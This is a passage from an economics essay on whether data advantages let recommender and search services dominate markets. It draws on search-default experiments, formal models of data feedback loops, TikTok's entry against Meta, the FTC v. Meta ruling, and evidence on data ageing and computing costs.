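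The model implies that $S$ would be about 18% on Google's Chrome browser if people knew how good both search engines were. Bing's share would then be about 12% with Google as the default and 46% with Bing as the default. The default alone accounts for this difference of 34 percentage points, since the search engines and people's tastes are the same in both cases. Google spends $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android phones.

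A default also affects what people believe about search engines, because people who never leave Google don't learn what Bing is like. The researchers estimated the effect of each friction by simulating the American desktop market with Google and Bing as the only choices. In the simulations, each search engine's results can improve as it gains users and their data.

| Simulated change | Google's share |
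|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| Chrome users have to choose a search engine | 87.6% |
| Everyone knows the true quality of both | 79.7% |
| No inattention, switching effort or mistaken beliefs | 75.7% |
| Bing is the default everywhere | 50.0% |
| Google shares its data with Bing | 88.9% |
| Google shares its data, and there are no frictions | 75.6% |

Most people preferred Google even without the frictions, which account for about 13 percentage points of its market share. Requiring people to choose a search engine makes little difference on its own, because most Chrome users choose Google as long as they underestimate Bing. When Google shares its data, its market share stays the same after rounding.

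This last result follows partly from the model's assumption that people who have never used Bing have a fixed opinion of it, so they can't respond when its results improve. The simulation without frictions avoids this problem, and sharing data still lowers Google's share by only 0.1 points there. The result also depends on an imprecise estimate of how people respond to worse results, so the researchers repeated the simulations with the strongest response that their 95% confidence interval allows. With shared data, Google's share was still 88.9%, and without frictions it fell from 75.3% to 74.8%.

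When the researchers reweighted the participants to resemble American computer users in age, income and education, the estimated response to worse results changed sign, as if people slightly preferred them. The reversal is almost certainly noise, and it shows how hard the effect is to measure with so few people.

Allcott and colleagues relied on their more speculative estimate of Bing's learning curve. They also left out Google's possible reaction, which could make the effect of sharing even smaller, and word of mouth, which could make the other changes more powerful. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the participants were younger, richer and better educated than Americans in general. Its conclusion also concerns a large competitor, and more data might do far more for one as small as Cliqz.

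Some of people's preference for Google could come from data it collected in earlier years. If Bing was once much worse, for example, people may have formed their opinion of it then and never checked again. The simulations can't show this, because they start from the preferences and beliefs people had in 2024.

These rival explanations probably apply to recommendation services too, but in different proportions. A film service isn't built into a browser as a search engine is, but its subscriptions usually renew automatically, so customers may also stay through inattention. Trials are less informative because a recommender needs time to learn a person's tastes (about 50 visits for the German news site), whereas Bing can answer a new user's first query well. Someone who tries a new film service for two weeks may therefore conclude that it is worse than her old one, even if it would be better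 after a year.

### Small differences and large purchases

None of these experiments tests Nadel's suggestion that small differences in accuracy may matter for large purchases such as holidays. Subscribers pay nothing extra to watch another film, and web searches are free. The purchases at Alibaba were mostly small. If the paper's figures are in yuan, the average order was about 82 yuan ($12), and even the furniture category included pillows and tableware.

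Customers gain more from better recommendations on larger purchases. Suppose better predictions make whatever Ruth chooses worth 1% more to her. She gains £30 on a £3,000 holiday but only 5p on a film she values at £5. She might well visit another travel site for £30, but she wouldn't change film services for 5p. How often she chooses also matters. If she watches 200 films a year, the gains add up to £10, and she can get them all by switching once.

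The browser experiment estimates how much users value accuracy when the stakes are low. In the model, users disliked the reversal of Bing's results as much as losing 2 cents every two weeks, during which the average participant made about 150 searches. A bad holiday wastes thousands of pounds and a year's leave, far more than the few seconds usually lost to a bad search result. The weak response to worse search results is therefore poor evidence against Nadel's point.

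Ruth also has to be able to tell which service is more accurate, which is harder for holidays than for films. She can try two film services for a month and compare dozens of recommendations. But if she takes one holiday a year, she never finds out how much she would have enjoyed the one the other site recommended, and she wouldn't notice a 1% difference anyway. She would have to rely on reputation, and the Google users' low opinion of Bing shows that reputation can be wrong. A travel site could therefore keep its customers because people believe it is the most accurate, even if it isn't.

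On the other hand, people take more care over large purchases, so inattention and defaults should matter less. Ruth would probably look at several sites, read reviews and ask friends before spending £3,000. This could help the most accurate site, because she would see its suggestion next to the others and might book it. But her own research also partly makes up for a less accurate site's weaker suggestions, much as search did for customers at Alibaba. Every site she visits can also record what she looked at, even though only one gets the booking.

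## When the feedback between data and customers ends in one firm

Data brings a firm customers, and customers bring it more data. This feedback need not end with one firm, because each round may add less than the one before. The outcome depends on how strongly the accuracy of recommendations responds to data and how strongly customers respond to accuracy.

### A small model of the loop

The following model is an illustration, not an estimate. Two firms compete in a series of rounds. Firm $i$ offers a quality of $v_i + \beta \ln d_i$, where $d_i$ is its data and $v_i$ covers everything else customers care about, such as price and catalogue. A larger $\beta$ means that data improves quality more. Customers choose according to the logit rule, a standard formula in economics that ties the ratio of market shares to the difference in quality:

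$$\frac{s_1}{s_2} = e^{\gamma(\text{quality}_1 - \text{quality}_2)}$$

A larger $\gamma$ means that customers are more sensitive to quality. Each firm's data is proportional to its market share in the previous round. Write $L$ for $\ln(s_1/s_2)$, which is zero when the firms split the market evenly. The difference in log data then equals the previous round's $L$, so

$$L_{\text{next}} = a + \gamma\beta L, \qquad a = \gamma(v_1 - v_2)$$

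$a$ stands for the leader's advantages other than data. It is the value $L$ would have if both firms had the same data, and $a = 0.4$ corresponds to a split of about 60:40.

If $a$ is 0.4 and $\gamma\beta$ is 0.5, half of each round's lead carries over to the next, so $L$ goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.7 and settles at 0.8. Whenever $\gamma\beta$ is below 1, $L$ settles at $a/(1-\gamma\beta)$. If $\gamma\beta$ is above 1, more than the whole lead carries over, so $L$ grows without limit and the market tips. The table shows the leader's share from a 60:40 start, also with $a = 0.4$.

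| Round | $\gamma\beta = 0.5$ | $\gamma\beta = 0.9$ | $\gamma\beta = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| 5 | 68% | 84% | 92% |
| 10 | 69% | 93% | 99.8% |
| Eventually | 69% | 98% | 100% |

When $\gamma\beta$ is 0.9, the leader ends up with 98% of the market even though the market never tips, because the loop multiplies the leader's other advantages by ten. A very high market share therefore doesn't prove that the market has tipped. Early growth doesn't reliably show it either, since the last two columns are only two points apart in the second round.

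Tipping matters when a better rival enters the market. Suppose an entrant has 1% of customers and a product that would win 60:40 if both firms had the same data. With $\gamma\beta$ at 0.5, it has 13% of the market after one round and 53% after three. With $\gamma\beta$ at 0.9, it takes eight rounds to overtake the leader. With $\gamma\beta$ at 1.1, its share shrinks, because it would need at least 1.8% to start growing. With $\gamma\beta$ at 1.5, it would need 31%. The firm with the better product therefore eventually leads from any starting share if $\gamma\beta$ is below 1, but a large enough head start outweighs a better product if $\gamma\beta$ is above 1.

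The estimates for Bing given earlier imply a $\gamma\beta$ of only about 0.01 or 0.02. If so, Google's near-monopoly on American desktop computers, where it leads Bing by roughly 89 to 11, comes almost entirely from advantages other than this feedback. For a search engine as small as Cliqz, $\gamma\beta$ could be much higher.

### When data makes improvements cheaper

The firms in this small model never decide anything. Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, let them choose how much to invest in quality. The gap in quality between the two firms, $\Delta$, determines their market shares. The better firm has a share of $(1+\Delta)/2$, so it gets half the customers when the gap is 0 and all of them when the gap reaches 1. Prices are fixed, and each customer brings in the same revenue, for example from advertising. The firms take turns to invest, and raising quality by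 $x$ costs

$$\frac{k x^2}{2} + \alpha x (1 - D)$$

where $D$ is the firm's market share in the previous round. The constant $k$ determines how quickly costs rise for bigger improvements, and $\alpha$ measures the importance of data. The second term is zero for a firm that served everybody and largest for a firm that served nobody.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.4 and the firms split the market 75:25. The second term then adds 0.1 per unit of quality to the larger firm's costs and 0.3 to the smaller firm's. The larger firm invests more, which widens the gap in quality, then in market share, and then in costs.

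Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that, from almost any starting point, one firm gets every customer if the firms compete for long enough. Only a narrow range of starting gaps lets both firms keep some customers in every round, and that range shrinks exponentially as the number of rounds grows. With $\alpha$ at 0.4 and $k$ at 1, the range covers less than 7% of the possible gaps over 30 rounds and less than 0.5% over 60.

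In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, the market tips even if data matters only slightly, whereas the small model has a threshold. They differ because quality accumulates in Prüfer and Schottmüller's model. A firm that was ahead last round keeps the same lead before anyone invests, and its cheaper investment then adds to that lead. In the small model's terms, $\gamma\beta$ is always above 1, so a weak data effect slows tipping but doesn't prevent it.

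Innovation falls once the market has tipped. A firm with no customers pays at least $\alpha$ for each unit of quality and can earn at most 0.5 from it in the same round. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 or more, investing earns no profit that round, and the leader could cancel any gain a round later at lower cost. The smaller firm therefore gives up, and the leader can stop investing too. The leader's data still protects it, because rivals know it could use that data if they came back. When Prüfer and Schottmüller let quality decay over time, the leader keeps investing, but not much.

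This result depends on assuming that a monopolist earns nothing extra from a better product, since every customer already buys from it. Netflix's recommendations, however, increase how often its existing subscribers watch. A service that sells advertising earns more when people spend more time on it, so it has a reason to improve its recommendations even without competitors.

In this model, an entrant without data has to win more than half the market at launch if its technology is no better than the incumbent's. Better technology reduces the share it needs, but the advantage has to be substantial, so some firms with better technology never enter. The incumbent may buy such a firm and combine the firm's technology with its own data, but this creates no competition.

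Dominance can also spread from one market to another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call two markets connected if data from one makes it cheaper to improve quality in the other. They show that a firm will enter a connected market if it is dominant enough in its original market and entry isn't too expensive. It could then enter a third market and a fourth, in what they call a domino effect. Traditional firms are especially vulnerable because they can't use customer data to make their own improvements cheaper.

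Film data helps a restaurant service mainly with new customers. That might be enough for a domino effect, since all of an entrant's customers are new at first. But the film data would initially have to help enough to win customers from firms that already have restaurant data.

### When firms can pay to learn

In Hagiu and Wright's model, data improves the product directly, and firms compete on price. An incumbent and an entrant each offer a product with a basic value plus value added by learning, which grows with the number of customers the firm has served. In the main version, learning eventually reaches a ceiling. All customers have the same tastes, so in each round they all buy from whichever firm offers the better deal.

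A firm that expects to learn a lot is willing to sell below cost at first. Suppose an incumbent and an entrant have the same costs. The incumbent has finished learning, and its service is worth £15 a year to each customer. The entrant's is worth £10 now, but would be worth £14 after a year of serving everybody and £18 after two. If the incumbent charges only its cost, the entrant has to charge £5 below cost in the first year and £1 below in the second to win customers. From then on, it can charge £3 above cost.

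If the firms treat a pound next year as worth 90p today, this plan is worth £18.40 per customer and the entrant takes the market. If they treat it as worth 50p, the plan loses £4 and the incumbent keeps the market. An incumbent can therefore lose the market despite its head start in data. The outcome depends on how much each firm can still learn, how quickly it learns and how long it is willing to wait.

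Hagiu and Wright find that when a product has only across-user or only within-user learning, the firm that wins is also the one that creates the most value for society. The conditions for winning are the same in both cases, but the winner earns more from across-user learning. When learning is within-user, customers know that they will be harder to win back later, so the winner has to offer them a better price now.

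If a product keeps improving while people use it, or has both kinds of learning, customers want to join the firm they expect others to join. An incumbent can then win simply because everybody expects it to, even if customers would be better off moving to the entrant together.

The model also assumes that costs are high enough to keep prices above zero, which doesn't fit services that are already free. A new video app can't easily charge less than its competitors. It can show fewer adverts or spend money on better videos, but users may value these less than a discount.

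### Why the two models disagree

Both models can end with a single firm, but for different reasons.

| | Prüfer and Schottmüller | Hagiu and Wright |
|---|---|---|
| What data does | Makes improvements cheaper | Improves the product directly |
| Limit to quality | None | Usually a ceiling |
| Data that counts | Last round's customers | All past customers |
| Prices | Fixed | Firms can sell below cost |
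| Customers' expectations | No effect | Can decide who wins |
| Why one firm serves everybody | Its lead in quality keeps growing | Customers have the same tastes, so all choose the better deal |

Hagiu and Wright's model is therefore more useful for studying which firm wins than whether several can survive. The limit to quality matters most for whether several can survive. Prüfer and Schottmüller compare their model with an older one by Cabral and Riordan, in which firms cut their costs through experience until they reach a minimum. Some customers in that model always prefer the smaller firm, so it keeps selling, reaches the same minimum later and ends up with half the market. Prüfer and Schottmüller accept that the smaller firm would catch up in a similar way in their own model if quality had an upper limit and some customers remained loyal.

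The same result holds in the small model. If accuracy levels off, $\beta$ falls towards zero as both firms collect more data. A market that was tipping can then stop tipping, if the smaller firm survives that long.

Accuracy is less likely to level off in short video than in film, because new videos keep arriving. But the new videos also make old records less valuable, so an entrant needs less data to catch up. Prüfer and Schottmüller's model includes an extreme case, in which only the previous round's customers count.

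### A worse algorithm with more users

Neither model describes how a service learns what to recommend. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, treat this learning as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a platform chooses among items whose appeal it doesn't know and learns from each user's response. The platform has to balance exploration, or recommending uncertain items to learn about them, against recommending the items that have done best so far. Two platforms each commit to an algorithm, and users then choose the platform they expect to serve them best over time.

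Suppose the best algorithm would get 90 recommendations in 100 right with data from all users, but only 60 with data from one user. The incumbent has all the users and a poor algorithm that gets 65 right. A person who moved alone to a rival with the best algorithm would get only 60 right recommendations, so nobody moves, even though everybody would get 90 if they all moved together.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a general version of this. When platforms keep their data separate, competition can leave users with any quality between the two limits (60 and 90 in the example). Once one platform has all the users, a rival can't enter as long as the incumbent does at least as well as the best algorithm would for a single user. Public information that both platforms can use raises that lower limit. If both can use a language model that already contains some information about films, the incumbent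 could therefore have to do better to keep rivals out.

The model probably overstates how hard entry is. In the model, users can't switch later, so a rival can't build up a following gradually. All users also like the same items, so the platform learns what is popular and not what suits each person. A service that learned mostly from each user's own history could do well with few users.

All three papers examine data sharing between competitors, and each finds a different effect. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing removes the larger firm's cost advantage and with it the pressure for the market to tip. Society may not gain, because two firms then pay for similar improvements, but their simulations suggest that it does when data matters a lot. Hagiu and Wright find that firms may offer customers smaller discounts if they expect to have to share their data. Jagadeesan and colleagues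 find that sharing can reduce exploration. If a rival's users have already tried the uncertain items, people prefer a platform that recommends the ones that turned out well. Both platforms then explore too little, which makes recommendations worse than they could be.

### TikTok's entry

TikTok launched in the United States in 2018 against rivals with far more users. Facebook already had almost 850 million monthly users worldwide in 2011. TikTok had 93 million monthly American users by September 2020 and more than 170 million by early 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in a case against Facebook's owner, Meta. In 2021, Meta estimated that downloading TikTok reduced the time Facebook users spent on Facebook by 17% to 26%.

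Meta's data did not stop TikTok's rise, partly because it was the wrong kind. Facebook and Instagram chose posts largely by who knew whom, while TikTok's algorithm chose videos by each person's interests. Meta's data was also out of date, because many long-standing users' friend lists had become lists of people they once knew. Posts from those people were less interesting than a well-chosen video from a stranger, and faster mobile networks and better AI made it possible to offer such videos all day.

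India's ban on TikTok in 2020 roughly indicates how much time the app was taking from Meta. An economist working for Meta compared India with a weighted average of other countries where use had followed the same pattern before the ban. Nine months after the ban, time on Facebook had risen by more than 60% in India and not at all in the comparison group. Time on Instagram had risen by 150% in India and about 25% in the comparison group.

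Small improvements in quality have much weaker effects. As an experiment, Facebook shows no adverts to a small group of users, who spend only 7% more time on it. People may barely react to a slightly better service and still switch in large numbers to a new kind of service. A low $\gamma$ measured from small changes would then underestimate how quickly a leader can lose customers.

TikTok's success may be consistent with Prüfer and Schottmüller's prediction that an entrant needs half the market at launch, because TikTok already had data when it started. Its Chinese owner, ByteDance, ran a similar app in China, and in 2018 it merged Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, into TikTok. TikTok could also count as the first large data-driven firm in the new market for short videos chosen by an algorithm. In that case, the model would predict that TikTok eventually takes that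 market.

No single firm has taken over the market for short videos so far. Meta added its own short videos, Reels, to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021, and YouTube added Shorts. By January 2025, Reels made up most of the time Americans spent on Instagram. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and gave up revenue by showing fewer adverts there than in other parts of its apps. This resembles the early losses in Hagiu and Wright's model. Meta's move into a related market also looks like the start of a domino effect, except that it didn't drive out TikTok or YouTube.

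Many people use several apps, which helps explain why all three services have survived. In the models, each customer chooses one firm per round, but people who use several apps leave data with each of them. Creators also often post the same video on several apps, so each company can learn who likes it. As a result, the larger service's lead in data is smaller than its lead in viewing time.

This is only one market over seven years, and in the small model a market can look divided for some time before it tips. All three competitors are also very large companies, so their coexistence doesn't show that a start-up with no existing users could join them.

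### The ruling in FTC v. Meta

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, sued Meta in 2020. It argued that Meta had protected a monopoly by buying Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC included only Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat and the much smaller MeWe in the market, which it called personal social networking. On November 18, 2025, the court ruled that TikTok and YouTube belong in the market too, and that Meta has no monopoly in it.

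Much of the court's reasoning concerns what it calls unconnected content, posts from accounts that a user has neither befriended nor followed. Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' content. Between early 2023 and January 2025, the share of time they spent on Reels more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. The court concluded that Meta's apps are "primarily recommendation systems hooked onto messaging tools".

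The court then looked at what people do when Meta's apps become less attractive. In the experiment it considered the best evidence, Meta's expert paid some of the 6,000 participants $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram, and they cut it by about two-thirds. He then divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of their time before the experiment. A ratio above 1 suggests that people see the app as a substitute, not just as something they use a lot anyway. For people who cut back on Instagram, the ratio was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.5 for YouTube, 2.4 for Facebook and 2.1 for Snapchat.

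Outages gave similar results. When Meta's apps went down for several hours in October 2021, TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, time on Instagram rose by 58% or 72%, depending on the measure. The court acknowledged that none of this evidence shows how people respond to a small drop in quality, the usual legal test for whether products compete. But the FTC had offered no measurements of substitution of its own.

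Meta's share depends on which apps are in the market and on how one measures use. These are the figures for 2025:

| Apps in the market | Measure | Meta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, MeWe, TikTok and YouTube | Time spent | About 30% |
| The same apps without YouTube | Time spent, FTC's expert | 54% |
| The same apps without YouTube | Time spent, outside data firm | 42% |
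| The same apps without YouTube | Monthly users, FTC's expert | 59% |
| The same apps without YouTube | Daily users, FTC's expert | 62% |

Shares of users are higher than shares of time because many people use several of these apps, and counting users gives two minutes on Instagram the same weight as two hours on TikTok. American courts have usually required a share of at least 65% or 70% before finding a monopoly. With YouTube excluded, Meta's share of time also fell, from 58% in 2022 to 54% in 2025. The figures cover all time on the apps, not just short videos, and predate the separation of TikTok's American data from its other records.

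The court did not have to decide whether Meta's data keeps competitors out, because it found that Meta's share was too small for a monopoly. It also ruled only on the present, since the law that the FTC used allows it to stop current or imminent violations, not to remedy past ones. The court accepted that the FTC's narrower market may have existed in 2012, 2014 or even 2020, so data could have helped Meta to dominate social networking before recommended videos changed the market.

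The FTC has appealed to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In its August response, Meta again stressed how little of its feeds now comes from friends (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported Meta (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). In early October 2026, the FTC was still pressing the court to reinstate the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

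The FTC's appeal will be hard to win because much of the ruling rests on findings of fact, which appeals courts usually overturn only for clear error (Congressional Research Service, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, 2025). According to *FTC Must Scale a Slick Wall to Revive Meta Suit*, the best result the FTC can realistically hope for is an order sending the case back to the district court.

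## Costs that grow with size and breadth

A leader's advantage can shrink because extra data stops helping, or because growth makes the leader's service worse or more expensive. In the small model of the feedback loop, diminishing returns move $\beta$ towards zero, while a diseconomy of scale would make it negative. For example, if $\gamma\beta$ were −0.25, a firm that would win 60% of the market on its other advantages alone would settle at 58%.

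### Why diminishing returns do not limit size

Suppose every film service has to reach the same accuracy. A firm with $n$ million customers pays £1 per customer to run the service, plus £10/$n$ per customer to make up for the data it lacks. Suppose also that each extra million customers adds $g$ pounds to the cost of serving every customer. The average cost is then

$$AC(n) = 1 + \frac{10}{n} + gn$$

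| Customers | Diminishing returns only ($g = 0$) | With a diseconomy ($g = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | £11.00 | £11.10 |
| 5 million | £3.00 | £3.50 |
| 10 million | £2.00 | £3.00 |
| 20 million | £1.50 | £3.50 |
| 40 million | £1.25 | £5.25 |

If diminishing returns are the only limit, each doubling of the number of customers saves half as much per customer as the one before, but it always saves something, so one database is the cheapest arrangement in a market of any size. Several firms may still survive. A firm with 20 million customers has a disadvantage of only 25p per customer against one with 40 million, and it can make up for that with a catalogue or design that its customers prefer.

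With the diseconomy, average cost is lowest at 10 million customers. Serving 20 million would cost one firm £70 million and two firms a total of £60 million. Two firms are cheaper only when the market exceeds about 14.1 million customers, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the size with the lowest average cost, as in Joskow's example.

A cost is a diseconomy of scale only if it more than doubles when the number of customers doubles. There are five main candidates, apart from legal duties that apply only to large firms.

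### Details that a general service leaves out

Nadel expected some specialists to survive by recording aspects of a product that a general service ignores. He mentioned guides that rate a restaurant's food, atmosphere and service separately, and magazines that judge equipment by the standards of serious cyclists. One company had built a database of 400,000 people to help students find a college with the lifestyle they wanted.

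It is less clear why a large firm couldn't do the same. Suppose it costs £200,000 a year to test bicycles thoroughly, and 100,000 people care about the results. The testing costs £2 per interested person whether a cycling site or a department of Amazon does it. The specialist has a lasting cost advantage only if breadth itself makes the large firm worse at serving the bicycle market. For example, managers of a general shop might neglect small markets, or negative transfer from other markets might make its predictions about bicycles less accurate.

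There is little evidence that attention to detail has protected specialists, but they can be cheap to run. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) reports that Mendeley, a service for researchers, paid Amazon $66 a month to host a recommender that served 2 million users, plus $30 to update it. These figures are old and cover only hosting, and they don't show that Mendeley kept its users because of its recommendations. Better evidence would be a specialist that kept its customers for years while a general service offered the same items and had more data.

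Large firms can now also record details about each item automatically, whereas Pandora needed a trained analyst for each song. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which a model processes each video's caption, tags, speech, on-screen text, cover image and five of its frames.

*LQ-Rec* (2026) shows how fine the resulting distinctions can be. Its system gives each Amazon product a series of codes learned from product descriptions and customers' past choices. In one case, products with the same first code were puzzles, and the second code separated floor puzzles from jigsaws, a distinction the system had not been programmed to make.

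Automation works best for details that appear in a description or a picture. Whether a saddle is still comfortable after 100 miles isn't on the product page, so somebody has to test it or ask people who have ridden that far. Specialists are most likely to keep an advantage in details like this.

### Records that lose their value

Old records become less useful as tastes and catalogues change. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022), in *Time and the Value of Data*, measured this with Reddit posts. They trained a small language model on text from one period, tested how well it predicted the next word in text from another, and calculated how much current text would have given the same accuracy. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful as 50 megabytes of current text.

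More old data can't fully make up for its age. In the earlier error formula, the term $b/m$ was the error from having only $m$ ratings of a film. If $b$ is again 20 and public opinion of the film has since shifted by an amount whose square is 0.1, old ratings leave an error of $0.1 + 20/m$, while fresh ones leave only $20/m$.

| Old ratings | Error they leave | Fresh ratings that would do as well |
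|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 67 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 167 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10002 | 200 |

A hundred old ratings keep two-thirds of their value, but a million lose almost all of it, because they are worth only as much as 200 fresh ratings. Valavi and colleagues prove more generally that even an infinite amount of outdated data is worth only a limited amount of fresh data, and that the proportion of value lost grows with the size of the dataset.

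Old data can even make predictions worse. A service that averages 1,000 fresh ratings has an error of 0.02. If it adds 9,000 old ratings and gives all the ratings equal weight, the error rises to 0.083, because the average now mostly reflects what people used to think. But a service with only 10 fresh ratings cuts its error from 2 to 0.28 by adding 90 old ones. Valavi and colleagues therefore suggest that small firms should build up a stock of data, and that growing firms should discard old records and rely on incoming data. A large firm that does this avoids the harm, so ageing makes its archive less valuable but doesn't put the firm at a disadvantage for being large.

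The speed of ageing varies a great deal by subject. Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2021), in *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage*, estimated how long 100 megabytes of Reddit posts took to lose half their value:

| Subject | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| Films | 26.5 |
| Food | 14.4 |
| Music | 6.4 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Ice hockey | 2.8 |

These figures describe how people talk about films, not which films they enjoy, so they are only a rough guide to how fast a preference database becomes outdated.

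Half-lives suggest how long an entrant would need to catch up. Suppose it attracts as many customers as an incumbent that has collected data for decades. If data loses value at a steady rate, the entrant's stock will be worth half as much as the incumbent's after one half-life. That would take three years for world news and more than 26 for films. An entrant with a tenth of the incumbent's customers would never have a stock worth more than a tenth of the incumbent's, however quickly the data aged. Ageing therefore reduces the advantage of starting earlier, but not that of having more customers now. Valavi and colleagues similarly warn that the need for fresh data could encourage concentration.

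### Search engines that kept less data

Two search engines provided a rough test of how much old records matter. Under pressure from a European data protection group, Yahoo cut how long it kept personal search logs from 13 months to 3 in December 2008. Bing went from 18 months to 6 in January 2010. *Search Engines and Data Retention* (Chiou and Tucker, 2017) used data on British internet users to measure how often people left each engine for another search page, which would suggest that the first search had failed. It compared each engine with competitors that had not changed their policy and found no detectable loss of accuracy.

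The result is more precise for Bing than for Yahoo. Over two months, the estimates rule out a rise of more than about 0.03 percentage points for Bing, but allow a rise of up to 0.22 points for Yahoo. A rise of 0.22 points would be about a quarter of the average share for a search site in the sample, which was about 0.85% of the clicks that left a search engine.

The policies mainly made old searches anonymous, for example by deleting the internet address that could link a search to a person. An engine can still learn from an anonymous record which result people clicked for a given query, so the study is better evidence about old personal histories than about the total stock of searches. The study also does not cover Google, the market leader, which did not change its policy.

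In 2011, Yahoo went back to keeping data for 18 months, saying it needed more data to personalise its services and keep up with competitors. Chiou and Tucker found no detectable effect of that change either.

### Computing costs and response times

A recommendation is useless if it arrives too late. According to *RelayGR* (2026), large services have a few hundred milliseconds to respond, which leaves only tens of milliseconds for the final ranking. Kuaishou, for example, handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each in under 500 milliseconds. To meet these limits, companies restrict how much of each person's history the model reads.

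Long histories are expensive because a standard transformer compares every event in a history with the others. Doubling the history roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Ding, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*, report the computing needed for each prediction at Meta, in trillions of arithmetic operations:

| Events in the history | HSTU, the older design | New design |
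|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.118 | 0.070 |
| 8,192 | 2.756 | 0.337 |
| 16,384 | 4.692 | 0.436 |

In the older design, a history about five times as long needed 40 times as much computing, though part of the increase came from a deeper model. The new design needs 91% less computing for the longest histories. It compares each event with only a limited number of others, and its later stages process only recent events. When Meta introduced the new design on a video service, a measure of viewing rose by 4.1%, while two broader measures of the service's health rose by only 0.2% and 0.04%.

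Other companies have found similar savings. *CCFormer* (2026) reports that, at Tencent, quadrupling the length of the history multiplied the computation by 5.7 for HSTU but by only 3.3 for a design that compresses the history. *Make It Long, Keep It Fast* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ByteDance system that compares each candidate video with the user's past events but skips the comparisons between past events, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history. The system also processes each history once and reuses the result for all the candidates, which reduced data transfer by 77% to 84%. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026) reports that sharing work in this way solved problems with slow training and slow responses at LinkedIn.

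All these costs depend on how much history the service reads about each person. A firm with 100 million customers needs about ten times as much computing as one with 10 million, so the cost per customer is about the same. But the larger firm can spread the cost of a redesign over more people. Kuaishou's new system costs 10.6% as much to operate as its old one. In the old system, communication and storage used more than half of serving resources. A small firm could adopt a published design, but it would still have to pay engineers to make it work.

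But breadth can raise the cost per customer. Suppose Ruth has 5,000 events in a film service and 5,000 in a restaurant service. If each service compares every event with every other, each makes about 25 million comparisons, or 50 million together. A combined service would make about 100 million. With ten such markets, a combined service would make ten times as many comparisons as ten separate ones. This is a diseconomy of scope, but it disappears in a design like ByteDance's, where cost is proportional to the length of the customer's history.

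More markets also mean a larger catalogue. *Keeping the Index Open* (2026) calculates that a model with a separate list of 512 numbers for each of 2.2 million items needs 4.2 gibibytes of memory for those lists, and 16.8 during training. At the same rate, a billion items would need about 7,600 gibibytes during training.

Kuaishou avoids this by describing each video with three codes from a fixed vocabulary, so that similar videos share codes. In tests of *LQ-Rec*, which also uses shared codes, response time stayed flat when the catalogue grew 27-fold, to 500,000 items. Memory still grew with the number of items, but at 16 bytes per item, the codes for all 500,000 would take up only 8 megabytes.

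### Learning from choices that the service caused

Suppose two new films would appeal to the same number of people, but one happens to get more clicks on its first day. The service recommends it more often, so it gets still more clicks. When engineers retrain the model, those clicks count as evidence that people prefer the film. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, describe how such loops can strengthen popularity bias, which favours items already popular, and incumbency bias, which favours established items over new ones. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) adds that some groups of users may receive steadily worse recommendations because they leave less data.

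Simulations support parts of this account. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users and compared systems trained once with systems retrained after every round. Retraining made users' choices more alike but no better. The users who benefited least from the recommendations had also been pushed furthest towards what others chose, so a specialist competitor could attract them.

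Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, used records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm to simulate users who sometimes followed a recommendation and sometimes chose for themselves. Over time, each simulated user's choices became less varied under every algorithm, and demand often became more concentrated on popular items. Experiments with real users give mixed results. In one that Fletcher and colleagues cite, Spotify's recommendations made each listener's podcasts less varied but increased variety across all listeners.

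A small service that learns from its own recommendations has the same problem as a large one, so none of this shows that the problem is worse for larger services. A large service can also correct it using a smaller share of its recommendations. Suppose a service has to show a new film to 1,000 randomly chosen people to find out how appealing it is. That takes up 1% of a day's recommendations at a service that makes 100,000 a day, but only 0.01% at one that makes 10 million.

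The loop may depend more on how many of a person's choices the service influences. If Ruth finds half her films through friends and other services, her film service can learn from choices it did not cause. A service that recommended nearly everything people watched would have few such choices. A monopolist could therefore lack evidence that an equally large firm with strong competitors would have. Random experiments would provide some of this evidence, but they would make some recommendations worse.

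### False ratings

Sellers gain more from a misleading recommendation if more people see it, so a large service is a more attractive target for manipulation. Nadel expected the problem to grow as sellers came to depend on these databases, though he offered no measurements to support his argument. He thought American law might already prohibit deliberately false entries, because they interfere with other people's business, and he wanted public bodies to make that widely known.

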